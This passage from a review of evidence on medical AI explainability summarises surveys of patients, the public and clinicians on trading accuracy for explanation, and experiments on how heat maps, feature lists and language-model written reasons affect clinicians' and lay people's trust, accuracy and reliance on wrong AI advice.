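This was the only question about giving up accuracy for an explanation. Busch and colleagues conclude that patients preferred explainable AI even if it was slightly less accurate. But the question gave no figures and did not describe the difference as slight. It also described the explainable system as highly accurate, so patients could reasonably have assumed that it was good enough and that the other was only a little more accurate. If the options had been 75% and 95% accurate, as in the experiment with deployers, the result might have been quite different.

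The 70.2% figure therefore suggests only that, when a system is already very accurate, most of these patients would rather understand its diagnosis than have an unspecified improvement in accuracy. It does not show how they would choose if the explainable system missed noticeably more diseases.

Busch and colleagues contrast their result with an earlier American survey by Khullar and colleagues, which they say found that 42% of patients felt uncomfortable with highly accurate AI diagnoses that came without an explanation. The 42% and 70% figures could both come from patients with similar views, because someone can feel comfortable with an unexplained diagnosis and still choose an explained one when offered both.

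Another question concerned the role of the doctor. Patients were to suppose that an AI was about as accurate as doctors and choose how they would like to get a diagnosis:

- The doctor and the AI make the diagnosis together, and the doctor makes the final decision: 72.9%
- The two make it together with equal authority: 13.6%
- The doctor makes it alone: 6.6%
- The AI makes it alone: 4.4%
- The two make it together, and the AI makes the final decision: 2.5%

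Almost four in five patients thus wanted the doctor to decide, with or without AI. The question stated that doctors and AI were equally accurate, so patients did not have to give up accuracy to keep the doctor in charge. Their answers therefore do not show what they would want if an AI were clearly better than their doctor.

A third statement came closer to that situation: "I would trust a highly accurate AI to make a vital decision for me." Of those who responded, 42.9% agreed, 29.9% disagreed and the rest were neutral. Many patients who prefer a doctor to have the final say would therefore also trust a highly accurate AI with a vital decision.

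The table compares the answers to the three questions by region. The percentages leave out patients who skipped a question.

| Region | Patients in the survey | Preferred explainable AI | Wanted AI to take part and the doctor to make the final decision | Would trust highly accurate AI with a vital decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Europe | 5,764 | 67.6% | 76.9% | 35.9% |
| Asia | 3,473 | 62.8% | 66.9% | 54.6% |
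| North America | 2,284 | 80.3% | 73.9% | 45.1% |
| South America | 1,336 | 80.8% | 72.0% | 39.1% |
| Africa | 728 | 72.1% | 68.9% | 42.5% |
| Australia | 221 | 73.4% | 79.9% | 37.0% |
| All | 13,806 | 70.2% | 72.9% | 42.9% |

Most patients in every region preferred the explainable system, but the majority was much larger in the Americas than in Asia. Patients in Asia were the most willing to trust AI with a vital decision and the least likely to insist that a doctor have the final say. Patients in Europe trusted AI least with vital decisions but were less likely than those in the Americas to choose the explainable system, so distrust of AI does not fully account for this preference.

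These figures describe patients at the participating hospitals and may not apply to whole regions. Hospitals did not select patients at random, and people who dislike questionnaires or have trouble reading would have been less likely to take part. Answers also varied considerably between hospitals.

Patients in worse health were less trusting of AI. Among those who described their health as very good, 50.4% would trust a highly accurate AI with a vital decision, compared with 26.0% of those in very poor health. The sickest patients were also far more likely to have a negative view of AI in medicine (55.8% against 6.6%), but there were only about 200 of them, and more than a quarter were in Africa. Trust was still lower among patients in poor health in a statistical model that allowed for differences between hospitals.

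Busch and colleagues suggest that people with serious illnesses may be more pessimistic because of depression, or may have lost confidence after a misdiagnosis or a long course of treatment. They did not test either explanation. Their findings are still a reason for caution about surveys of mostly healthy people, since those who depend most on medical decisions may trust AI less.

The preference for explainable AI hardly varied between groups of patients. Busch and colleagues report that most differences by gender, age, education, health and knowledge of AI were not significant. In Denmark, Ploug and colleagues found that illness and recent hospital stays did not affect the weight people gave to explanation.

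The survey also shows that patients disagree about what makes a system accurate. When asked which errors they would rather accept, 46.5% preferred an AI that almost never misses a diagnosis but often gives false alarms, 36.3% preferred one that almost never gives false alarms but sometimes misses a diagnosis, and 17.2% wanted a balance. Two patients who both chose "a higher accuracy" may therefore have wanted different systems.

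### A national survey in the UK

Surveys based on random samples are a better guide to national opinion. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* (2025) presents the second wave of a survey that the institute runs with the Alan Turing Institute. In October and November 2024, 3,513 UK residents took part, 62% of those invited from a randomly recruited panel.

Respondents first read that many AI systems aim to make decisions faster and more accurately than a human can, but that it may not always be possible to explain how they did so. They then considered four statements. The Alan Turing Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* (2023), which covers the first wave, gives the full wording. In shortened form, the statements are:

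- The most accurate decision is more important than an explanation.
- In some circumstances, AI should give an explanation even if this makes the decision less accurate.
- AI should always give an explanation, even at the cost of accuracy in every case.
- People should make every decision themselves instead of leaving it to a computer, and should be able to explain it.

In 2024, only 8% put accuracy first. According to the Ada Lovelace Institute, 62% thought an explanation should always accompany a decision, and 37% thought humans should make the decisions. These three figures add up to more than 100%, so if respondents picked one statement each, as they did in the first wave, the 62% and the 37% must overlap. The 62% most likely includes the 37%, which would mean that about 25% wanted AI always to explain its decisions at the expense of accuracy and 37% did not want AI to decide at all.

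People who chose the last statement rejected both the accurate system and the explainable one, so they were not choosing between two kinds of AI. A quarter of the public, rather than almost two thirds, therefore clearly accepted less accurate AI in every case in return for an explanation.

In the first wave, 10% put accuracy first, 26% wanted an explanation in some circumstances, 22% always wanted one and 31% wanted humans to decide. The combined share for the last two answers rose from 53% to about 62% between the waves. This is more than a trivial difference, although the Ada Lovelace Institute sees little change. The samples differ in composition, so some or all of the rise may not reflect a change in opinion.

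Answers differed by age in both waves. In 2024, people aged 18 to 34 most often said that AI should explain itself in some circumstances, while those aged 55 and over most often said that humans should always make the decisions.

The 8% is a poor estimate of how many people would put accuracy first in medicine. The question was about AI decisions in general, so respondents may have thought of loans, benefits or job applications. Like most of the UK jurors, a respondent might want the most accurate system for diagnosing strokes but an explanation when AI rejects a job applicant. They would probably choose the second statement, because it calls for an explanation "in some circumstances", and so be counted among those who value explanation even though they prefer accuracy in health care.

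Other answers in the same survey suggest that people do distinguish medicine from other uses of AI. For AI that assesses cancer risk from a scan, 41% were concerned about how transparent its decisions would be, compared with 54% for AI that assesses loans or eligibility for benefits. More people worried that professionals would rely too heavily on the cancer system (64%) or that it would be hard to hold anyone accountable for its mistakes (50%).

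In the first wave, 32% of respondents were concerned about the transparency of AI in cancer scans, and that share has since grown. Cancer risk assessment still had the best balance of perceived benefits over concerns among the eight uses in the survey. Respondents could select any number of benefits and concerns. Most (85%) expected earlier detection of cancer, and 46% expected the AI to be more accurate than doctors.

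## What clinicians and other professionals say they want

Most physicians say they prefer AI that explains itself. When providing an explanation makes a system less accurate, professionals usually give accuracy more weight, as the public does in many experiments. But clinicians have their own reasons to want explanations, because they must act on a system's output and are accountable for the result.

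### Surveys in which explanation costs nothing

Diprose and colleagues (2020) surveyed 170 physicians about a hypothetical machine-learning calculator that estimates the risk of pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. According to *I don’t think people are ready to trust these algorithms*, a study of trust in AI for rare diseases, the scenario gave a risk estimate and a treatment recommendation. The researchers took the physicians' intended actions as a sign of their trust in the calculator.

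Diprose and colleagues found that 88% of physicians preferred explainable AI, and that explainability was strongly associated with physicians' understanding of the AI and their trust in it. However, van der Veer and colleagues point out that physicians were not asked to give up any accuracy for explainability, so the 88% does not show how strong the preference is.

German anaesthesiologists and internists made a more demanding request in *Artificial Intelligence to support ethical decision-making for incapacitated patients*, a survey about software that would predict what treatment patients would want when they can no longer say so themselves. More than 70% fully agreed that they wanted to understand and retrace the algorithm's steps. An interpretable model could meet this demand, but a list of important factors would not. The subject may have influenced the answers, because such predictions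 are hard to verify. This survey did not make physicians choose between explanation and accuracy either.

Van der Veer and colleagues suggest why physicians might care more about explanation than patients do. Patients already rely on someone else's judgement, so relying on a system's is less of a change for them. Physicians are used to making the decision themselves and may have to justify it, which is difficult if they do not know why the system recommended it.

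### Trading explanation for missed cancers

A choice experiment on breast cancer screening did make clinicians weigh explanation against accuracy. Hendrix (2020), in *Using Health Economics Tools to Enhance the Clinical Utility*, surveyed 91 primary care providers in the United States, who order mammograms but do not read them. In each of 15 tasks, the providers compared two AI systems and could also choose a radiologist working alone. They were told that the average American radiologist misses about 15% of cancers and gives 11% of healthy women a false alarm.

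The table applies the usual range formula to Hendrix's coefficients.

| Attribute | Least and most preferred levels | Range | Relative importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Misses 15% of cancers; misses 6% | 2.68 | 28.3% |
| Specificity | False alarm for 15% of healthy women; for 6% | 1.68 | 17.7% |
| Explanation | Nobody can understand the rationale; clinicians can | 1.56 | 16.5% |
| Evidence | Observational data; randomised trial | 1.24 | 13.1% |
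| Radiologist's role | Reviews no images; reviews all | 1.16 | 12.2% |
| Training data | Represents 50% of patients well; 100% | 1.16 | 12.2% |

Sensitivity ranked first, specificity second and explanation a close third. Hendrix, who had expected sensitivity and explanation to matter most, concludes that high accuracy or diverse training data can make up for a rationale that nobody understands.

Even so, the average respondent would have given up a good deal of sensitivity for an explanation. A rationale that clinicians can understand, instead of none, adds 1.56 to a system's utility. Raising the share of missed cancers from 6% to 11% subtracts 1.22, and each percentage point beyond that subtracts about 0.365. The explanation is therefore worth

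5 + (1.56 − 1.22) / 0.365 = 5.9 percentage points of sensitivity

The average respondent would be indifferent between an unexplained system that misses 6% of cancers and an understandable one that misses about 12%. Both miss fewer cancers than the average radiologist, which may have made the lower accuracy easier to accept. The calculation assumes that utility falls evenly between the miss rates used in the survey.

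The respondents fell into three groups. For about 45%, sensitivity was at least twice as important as any other attribute. Another 24% cared most about having a radiologist confirm every image, and the remaining 31% gave the attributes similar weight. Explanation accounted for 13% to 17% of the weight in each group and was not the most important attribute in any of them.

Only 22 of the 91 respondents answered a mailed invitation. The other 69 joined through snowball sampling, in which participants pass the survey on to people they know. Their views may therefore be more alike than those of primary care providers in general.

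Professionals in other choice experiments also put accuracy first. Zhang and colleagues' review lists seven studies of professionals. Three of these included explainability, and effectiveness ranked first in all three. They were Hendrix's experiment, a survey of 82 radiation oncology professionals in Australia, and *Radiologist preferences for artificial intelligence-based decision support during screening mammography interpretation* (2022). In the last, 66 American radiologists preferred a tool that found 94% of cancers while marking fewer than a quarter of examinations. They wanted to see its marks only after finishing their own review.

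### What German radiologists would pay for

Explanation was not an option in *Physicians’ preferences and willingness to pay for artificial intelligence-based assistance tools* (von Wedel and Hagist, 2022). In this choice experiment, 114 German radiologists completed ten tasks, each offering two AI tools and the option of choosing neither. The tools differed in five ways:

- application: marking lesions on routine scans, shortening MRI scans or sorting mammograms
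- quality: the same as the radiologist's own work or better
- time saved: 10%, 30% or 50%
- price: €3, €6 or €9 per examination
- provider: a scanner manufacturer, an established software company or a start-up

Time savings had a relative importance of 38.0%, followed by the application (31.5%), quality (22.2%) and the provider (8.3%). These percentages exclude price. With price included, relative importance based on the published coefficients is 31% for price, 26% for time savings and 15% for quality. Radiologists would pay about €5.16 more per examination for a tool that saved 50% of their time instead of 10%, and about €3.01 more for better quality.

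As in the Danish survey, quality measured only the value of doing better than a doctor, so its low weight does not mean that radiologists would accept a less accurate tool to save time. Von Wedel and Hagist originally included a "worse" level, but removed it because the radiologists who tested the survey avoided every tool that had it. They add that German practices are paid by volume, with little financial reward for better quality. The average respondent wrote 43 reports a day.

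Von Wedel and Hagist report an 81% probability that radiologists would adopt an average tool, but their formula leaves out the price, so the figure applies to a free tool. At €6 per examination, the probability under the same model is about 62%.

The study's omission of explanation is weak evidence about what radiologists want. The researchers drew up a list of seven attributes from existing products, published studies and interviews with five radiologists. They later dropped automatic reports and automatic suggestions of alternative diagnoses, but explanation was not among the original seven. This suggests that it was not an obvious concern when these radiologists thought about buying a tool. However, five people are too few to represent the profession, and the 114 respondents had no chance to say whether explanation mattered to them.

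### Which explanations clinicians prefer

In several recent studies, clinicians saw different kinds of explanation and were asked which they found most helpful. In *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* (Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues, 2025), ten clinicians at a hospital in Pavia, Italy, reviewed predictions of whether patients with COVID-19 needed to be admitted. Five specialised in infectious diseases and five in emergency medicine.

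Each clinician assessed ten real cases with three explanations. One came from a Bayesian network, an interpretable model that represents how factors depend on each other. The other two, SHAP and AraucanaXAI, were post-hoc explanations of a black-box model. SHAP showed how much each factor had contributed, and AraucanaXAI built a small decision tree around the patient's case. The clinicians rated how easy each explanation was to understand and how much it helped them make a decision.

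Participants liked SHAP best because it was simple, even though it was used with a black box and they were also shown an interpretable alternative. Explanations that were easier to understand generally also seemed more useful for the decision, but this link was weak and not statistically significant when emergency physicians rated AraucanaXAI.

The clinicians also disagreed with each other. Bergomi and colleagues had two people rate each case and measured their agreement with weighted kappa, which is 0 when ratings agree no more than expected by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. No pair reached 0.4 for any of the three methods. Ratings of the Bayesian network differed significantly by specialty and years of experience.

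*Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT* (Baskerville, Willaime and colleagues, 2026), a British study, compared explanations with a black box. Ten nuclear medicine radiologists assessed how far lung cancers had spread. They first judged each scan themselves, then saw an AI recommendation and finally an explanation, and could change their assessment at each step. A consultant radiologist had prepared the recommendations and explanations from real reports, so the study did not use a working AI system.

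The table shows how likely the radiologists were to adopt a system with each type of explanation. A score of 3 meant they were as likely to adopt it as a black box, and 5 was the highest score.

| Explanation | What it showed | Median score | More likely than a black box | Less likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input feature attribution | Heat map of influential areas | 5.0 | 10 of 10 | 0 |
| High-level concepts | Plot of general patterns the AI had learned | 4.5 | 9 of 10 | 0 |
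| Global algorithmic transparency | Decision tree of the AI's logic | 4.0 | 8 of 10 | 1 |

All three results were statistically significant. If each radiologist had been equally likely to lean either way, the chance of all ten favouring heat maps would have been 1 in 1,024. The study's test of usefulness is much less informative because Baskerville and colleagues compared the scores with 1, the lowest point on the scale, so any score above the minimum counted as evidence that an explanation was useful.

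Small samples can reveal a nearly unanimous preference, but they can't reliably rank the alternatives. If the ten radiologists had been a random sample, their unanimous result for heat maps would suggest that at least about 69% of their colleagues agreed. Six of the nine with a recorded ranking put heat maps first, but the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 30% to 93%.

These ten experts were not a random sample, and all of them are co-authors of the study. They had to imagine the black box for comparison, and the explained system was no less accurate. The study therefore shows that they welcomed explanations when accuracy was not reduced. Only one of them changed an assessment after seeing an explanation.

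The largest of these comparisons, *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians* (Brown, Oguss and colleagues, 2026), had 39 participants, all nurses or physicians at two American health systems. A real neural network predicted that five synthetic patients were at high risk of dying or needing intensive care. For each patient, participants saw which factors had raised the predicted risk, which changes would have lowered it, and a rule sufficient to produce the prediction.

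Participants rated how strongly they agreed that each type of explanation increased their trust, on a scale from −2 to 2. The list of factors scored highest (0.54), followed by the changes (0.37) and the rule (0.30). The differences in trust were no longer statistically significant when participants judged each type overall at the end. Almost half (18 of 39) wanted several types together, but 30 preferred a few important factors to a complete list.

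Physicians considered explanations more important after seeing them, while nurses' opinions did not change significantly. Brown and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that physicians use explanations to work out a diagnosis or treatment, whereas nurses more often follow set protocols.

Participants in the Italian, British and American studies favoured explanations that show which factors or areas mattered. But in *Human-Centered design requirements for clinical decision support in cardiac surgery perfusion*, perfusionists, who operate heart-lung machines during surgery, preferred decision trees. One said a tree helped them construct their own decision.

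Clinicians may also prefer an explanation for reasons that have little to do with how well it describes the model. In *Visual explanations for polyp detection*, doctors preferred explanations that came from the model itself to ones produced by a separate method. Their comments suggested that this preference may have been based on something more superficial than an understanding of what each explanation conveyed.

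### Why professionals want explanations

Explanations can help clinicians decide whether to accept an output. Experts interviewed for *Realizing the promise of machine learning in precision oncology* said this matters when a physician and an algorithm disagree. One thought it would be hard to convince physicians of a black-box prediction that went against their clinical intuition. The 14 Australian experts in *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* valued explanations most in complex or unfamiliar situations, provided they were clear, plausible and actionable.

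Many clinicians would accept a system without an explanation if they could be sure it was right. *Contrasting attitudes towards current and future artificial intelligence applications* (Hughes-Noehrer, Channer and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 23 British clinicians about software that interprets electrocardiograms (ECGs), recordings of the heart's electrical activity. The researchers defined explainability strictly, as the ability to understand every step from input to output. Most interviewees had no particular wish for this as long as high accuracy was guaranteed. The researchers were developing an explainable ECG algorithm themselves, so they had no obvious reason to encourage this answer.

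Some interviewees compared AI with their own judgement, which also relied on instinct they could not fully explain. Others said emergencies leave no time to study a computer's reasoning. One emergency physician said, "In clinical practice, I actually want to know less." Interviewees still liked pictures highlighting the part of the ECG the software had used.

Their condition that accuracy be guaranteed matters because no hospital can guarantee that a particular result is correct. The same clinicians distrusted the ECG software they already had, which one called "wildly inaccurate". Clinicians may still want an explanation to check a result they doubt, even if they would ignore one from a system they trusted.

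Accountability is another reason. Some of the oncology experts asked who would be liable for harm caused by an algorithm's errors. In *Primary Care Provider Preferences Regarding Artificial Intelligence in Point-of-Care Cancer Screening* (Ahluwalia, Schapira and colleagues, 2025), 99 American clinicians chose who should be responsible for regulating medical AI, and could select more than one answer. While 76% chose the federal government, only 25% chose individual providers. Most evidently did not want to vouch for the systems on their own authority. The response rate was only 14%, and nearly three quarters of respondents worked at one hospital.

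Clinicians also have to talk to patients about results. One of the ECG interviewees thought patients would be reassured to know that doctors understood their machines. But doctors may not need an explanation of the model for these conversations. Emergency physicians in *Physicians’ Perceptions of Clinical Decision Support to Treat Patients With Heart Failure* found a numerical risk estimate helpful when speaking to patients and other specialists, although they understood little about how the models worked. Several relied instead on their trust in the department's leaders.

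### Developers, managers and regulators

There is much less evidence about professionals who build, buy or approve medical AI. *I don’t think people are ready to trust these algorithms* notes that little research has examined developers' views. Baskerville and colleagues cite a finding that only 22% of studies of explainable AI involve any users, and that 23% of those studies involve experts in the field. This means that about one study in 20 consults such experts. They also say that knowledge of what different groups, including regulators and developers, want from explanations is limited.

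Not all technical experts consider explanations necessary. Two participants in the precision oncology interviews called explainability overrated and said it could not be achieved without reducing performance. Others in the same study considered it essential for adoption. Hughes-Noehrer and colleagues add that developers and clinicians often mean different things by explainability, so a developer could provide what a hospital asked for and still disappoint its doctors.

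Many of the German radiologists ran a practice or a hospital department, so their answers provide some indirect evidence about managers. Von Wedel and Hagist found that these radiologists were more sensitive to price than their colleagues, but the survey cannot show whether they would have paid extra for an explanation.

### Whether professionals overestimate patients' wish for explanation

If physicians want explanations more than patients do, they may also overestimate how much patients want them. The best evidence for this seems to be that 88% of physicians in Diprose and colleagues' survey preferred explainable AI, while 86% to 92% of UK jurors chose accuracy for medical uses. The people from industry who questioned the jurors' votes in discussions with the ICO also seem to have expected the public to want explanations more than the jurors wanted them.

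However, the jurors had to sacrifice accuracy to get an explanation, and the physicians did not. This difference alone could account for the contrast. In the German skin cancer survey, where patients and dermatologists faced similar choices, patients ranked explainability first and dermatologists ranked accuracy first. Hekler and Buettner conclude that patients' preferences depend heavily on context, so a clinician who expects patients to want explanations could be right in one setting and wrong in another.

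The claim also concerns what professionals think patients want. A direct test would ask clinicians to predict which system their patients would choose, then offer patients the same choice. The ECG interviews come closest to this, and they give the claim little support. Hughes-Noehrer and colleagues report that clinicians were ambivalent about whether patients would prefer explainable AI, and one said explanations usually made patients more anxious. Overall, the clinicians thought patients wanted accurate systems that doctors could trust, with a clinician responsible for the outcome. In the 43-country survey, 70% of hospital patients preferred an explainable system, so some of these clinicians may be underestimating their patients' interest in explanations.

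## Experiments on what explanations do to trust and decisions

People who want medical AI to explain itself may hope to understand the system, know when to trust it, avoid errors or be able to object to a result. Researchers have tested most of these hopes by comparing what people think and do with and without an explanation. Explanations tend to make people feel that they understand a system, and often increase their trust in it. They have a smaller and less consistent effect on the accuracy of decisions, and often fail to protect people from the AI's errors.

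### The feeling of understanding

Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge (2021), in *Understanding, explaining, and utilizing medical artificial intelligence*, argue that people are reluctant to use algorithms partly because they overestimate how well they understand doctors. They report five experiments with 2,699 people and a field test with online adverts. Cadario (2020) gives the main averages in an earlier poster.

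In the first experiment, participants rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, their understanding of how a doctor or an algorithm examines skin scans for cancer. They then tried to explain the steps and rated their understanding again. The average rating fell from 5.08 to 4.52 for the doctor but only from 3.99 to 3.83 for the algorithm, which reduced the gap between them by more than a third. Trying to explain a doctor's reasoning apparently made people realise how little they knew about it.

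Two later experiments tested whether a brief explanation makes people more willing to use an algorithm. Some participants saw a diagram of how the doctor or the algorithm reaches a diagnosis. One diagram showed the algorithm comparing a photo of a mole with collections of harmless and cancerous moles, then judging the risk by similarity. All participants rated how likely they were to use a service that relied on the doctor or the algorithm.

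The diagram raised willingness to use the algorithm from 4.61 to 5.31 in one experiment and from 4.66 to 5.49 in the other. It did not make people less willing to use a doctor. In the first experiment, people became as willing to use the algorithm as the doctor. In the second, willingness to use the doctor remained 0.58 points higher, even though people felt they understood both about equally well. A lack of understanding was therefore not the only reason for their reluctance to use the algorithm.

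For the field test, the researchers placed adverts for a skin cancer app on Google, which displayed them 14,013 times. One advert stated that the algorithm checks whether moles are cancerous. The other added that it compares their shape, size and colour with those of cancerous moles. People clicked on the first advert 3.29% of the time and on the second 6.36%. The extra detail in the second advert may have attracted attention for reasons unrelated to understanding, and people who clicked did not necessarily use the app.

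These experiments measured how well people felt they understood the algorithm, not whether they could predict its results or notice its mistakes. The diagrams and adverts described the method in general but did not explain individual results. A company could draw an equally clear diagram for an inaccurate algorithm, and people might well become more willing to use it too.

### Clinicians' confidence and trust

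Trust helps clinicians only if they trust an AI system more when it is right than when it is wrong. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024) measured trust, confidence and accuracy separately. In three rounds, 116 clinicians distinguished melanomas from harmless moles, first alone, then with the AI's diagnosis, and finally with its diagnosis and an explanation.

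The explanation named features that dermatologists look for, such as an irregular pattern of lines, and outlined them on the image. The system checked for each feature, then diagnosed melanoma if it found at least two signs of melanoma. The listed features therefore determined the diagnosis, unlike those in a post-hoc explanation.

The table compares the last two rounds. Balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity. For confidence and trust, the table combines the separate averages that Chanda and colleagues published for diagnoses the AI was more certain about and those it was less certain about.

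| Measure | AI diagnosis only | AI diagnosis with explanation | Statistically significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 72.3% | 73.2% | No |
| Confidence in own diagnosis | 7.52 | 7.78 | Yes |
| Trust in the AI | 6.72 | 6.95 | Yes |
| Agreement with the AI | 77.1% | 79.5% | Yes |
| Agreement when the AI was wrong | 63.0% | 67.9% | No |

Clinicians working alone were 66.2% accurate, so nearly all of the improvement came from seeing the AI's diagnosis. The explanation made them more confident and trusting but not significantly more accurate.

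Chanda and colleagues report increases of 12.25% in confidence and 17.52% in trust, but the averages in the table rise by only about 3.5%. The researchers probably calculated the percentage change for each image and then averaged these changes, which exaggerates increases. If one rating rises from 2 to 4 (+100%) and another falls from 4 to 2 (−50%), the average rating stays the same, but the average percentage change is +25%.

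A useful explanation should make clinicians less likely to agree with a wrong diagnosis. In this experiment, agreement with wrong diagnoses rose by 4.8 percentage points (confidence interval −1.2 to 10.9). Because the interval includes zero, the experiment cannot establish whether the explanations increased over-reliance (following an AI system when one should not), but there is no sign that they reduced it.

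A follow-up, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025), did find an improvement in accuracy. The system had been improved and displayed only the explanation it was most confident about. With explanations, the accuracy of 76 dermatologists rose from 79.9% to 82.7%. Each diagnosed 16 images, so the average gain was less than half an extra correct diagnosis per person. Accuracy improved for 34 dermatologists, fell for 20 and stayed the same for 22.

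The dermatologists saw the explanations on their second look at the same images, so familiarity may have contributed to the gain. Chanda and colleagues consider this unlikely, because earlier research suggests doctors remember medical images poorly. Eye tracking also showed that dermatologists looked at more points on the screen when they disagreed with the AI, whether or not it gave an explanation, so they evidently did not accept every diagnosis without checking it.

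Heat maps added little to neurosurgeons' accuracy in reading brain scans. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, describes a test in which 35 neurosurgeons were 82.5% accurate alone, 87.7% accurate with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% accurate with both the prediction and a heat map. The difference between the last two figures was not statistically significant. The review rated this study as one of only eight with a low risk of bias.

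### Patients' trust in doctors who use AI

Patients often see only the doctor, so their trust may depend more on how the doctor uses AI than on what the AI can explain. *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust* (Schaffernak, Cecil and colleagues, 2026) tested this in two vignette experiments with 489 and 570 people in Germany. Participants imagined being the patient in four eye consultations, including an emergency and a routine screening.

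In the first experiment, the doctor used no AI, an AI that highlighted features in images of the retina, or an AI that also suggested a diagnosis. The doctor always made the final decision. On a scale from 1 to 7, trust in that decision averaged 5.28 without AI and 5.37 with highlighting, but 5.00 when the AI also suggested a diagnosis.

The second experiment also varied when the doctor looked at the AI's output.

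| How the doctor used AI | Trust in the decision | Willingness to follow the advice |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 5.17 | 5.54 |
| AI highlighted features, viewed with the images | 5.51 | 5.89 |
| AI highlighted features, viewed after the doctor's own assessment | 5.54 | 5.84 |
| AI suggested a diagnosis, viewed with the images | 4.87 | 5.38 |
| AI suggested a diagnosis, viewed after the doctor's own assessment | 5.35 | 5.67 |

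People trusted the decision least when the doctor saw the AI's diagnosis before forming an opinion. When the doctor assessed the images first, trust rose by almost half a point and no longer differed significantly from trust in a doctor who used AI only to highlight features. Willingness to follow the advice varied less, perhaps because every consultation ended with a worrying result that called for action.

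Participants' comments suggest that timing mattered because many feared a wrong suggestion from the AI would influence the doctor. They wanted the AI to provide a second opinion. The German skin cancer patients in Haggenmüller's survey similarly wanted the doctor to decide independently first.

The two experiments show that information about the doctor's procedure can change trust even when nobody explains the algorithm. Neither varied whether the patient received an explanation of the AI's output, so they cannot show how much an explanation would add. Some participants wrote that they would have liked the doctor to tell them more about the AI.

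The participants were mostly employees studying part-time, and their average age was about 25. Older patients with eye disease might react differently. Schaffernak and colleagues excluded people who misremembered how the doctor had used AI, but including them produced largely the same results.

### Whether explanations expose errors

An explanation could protect patients by showing a clinician that the AI reached its result for a bad reason. Jabbour and colleagues tested this in an experiment published in *JAMA* in 2023 and described in the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. The participants were 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in the United States. According to The Hospitalist, they judged nine cases of acute respiratory failure between April 2022 and January 2023.

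For some cases, an AI model rated how likely it was that the patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. About half of the participants saw only these ratings. The others also saw a heat map of the areas of the chest X-ray that had influenced the model.

Without AI, about 73% of diagnoses were correct. A reasonably accurate model raised this figure by 2.9 percentage points without heat maps and by 4.4 points with them. The researchers also trained some models to be biased, such as one that rated pneumonia as likely whenever a patient was 80 or older. Biased models lowered accuracy by 11.3 points, to about 62%.

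The heat maps did not help clinicians recover from the loss in accuracy, even though they highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density (a sign of age), that should have revealed the models' bias. Jabbour's explanation is that clinicians have to understand both the heat map and what it shows about the model. For example, someone who sees a highlighted area near the ribs might assume that the model is using the lung behind them. Rudin identified this weakness in heat maps.

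The biases were deliberate and probably cruder than those in most commercial products. Participants also saw only a few cases, so they had little chance to learn that a model was unreliable. The result therefore applies best to clinicians who are new to a system.

More recent research confirms that wrong AI advice lowers clinicians' performance. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a 2026 review, found this effect in nine of ten studies. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* (2026), clinicians diagnosed 62.5% of cases correctly when the AI was right and 40.0% when it was wrong. Their confidence did not follow the AI's accuracy, so feeling sure was not a reliable sign that the advice was good.

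*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) found signs that doctors adopted the AI's wrong suggestions, but the difference from doctors without AI was not statistically significant. Access to the AI made doctors more likely to include the correct diagnosis among their top three.

Explanations sometimes help people tell good advice from bad. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a 2026 review of 57 studies, identified 11 in which clinicians' trust matched the AI's competence. In one, explanations made clinicians better at accepting correct recommendations and rejecting wrong ones. Three of the 11 still reported problems such as over-reliance, particularly when explanations seemed very reassuring or clinicians were short of time.

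Some experiments cannot detect over-reliance. In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (2024), the AI's advice was correct in every case, so any explanation that persuaded clinicians to agree with it would have improved their results, even if it would have been just as persuasive for wrong advice.

Many explanation methods have not been tested with users. According to *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point*, a systematic review found 37 studies of explainable AI for skin cancer images, but only three examined how the explanations affected people's performance or confidence.

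### Written explanations from language models

Language models can generate explanations in ordinary sentences, which most people find easier to read than a heat map. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such explanations help. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026 under a different title, according to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*.

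In the first of two experiments, 623 people without medical training judged whether photos showed a melanoma or a harmless mole. Each person saw 12 photos, and the AI diagnosed ten of them correctly. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of four forms of AI support. One gave only the AI's diagnosis, and the other three each added a different explanation: a heat map, a set of similar images, or reasons written by the language model GPT-4V.

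The table shows how AI support changed participants' accuracy, in percentage points.

| AI support | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis and confidence level only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| With heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| With similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| With written reasons | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Written reasons led to the largest improvement when the AI was right and the largest decline when it was wrong, as one would expect if the reasons mainly made people more likely to follow the AI. Participants did better overall because the AI was right five times out of six.

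The figures also show how the value of written reasons depends on the AI's accuracy. Compared with the diagnosis alone, they added 4.8 points when the AI was right and cost 6.5 points when it was wrong. If p is the share of cases in which the AI is right, the average benefit of adding written reasons is

4.8p − 6.5(1 − p) percentage points

The benefit is 2.9 points when the AI is 83% accurate, as in the experiment, falls to zero at about 58% accuracy and becomes a loss below that. This assumes people would respond the same way to a less accurate AI, although they might start to distrust it. It also treats all mistakes as equally serious, whereas missing a melanoma is usually worse than worrying about a harmless mole. Most of the improvement in the experiment came from recognising harmless moles.

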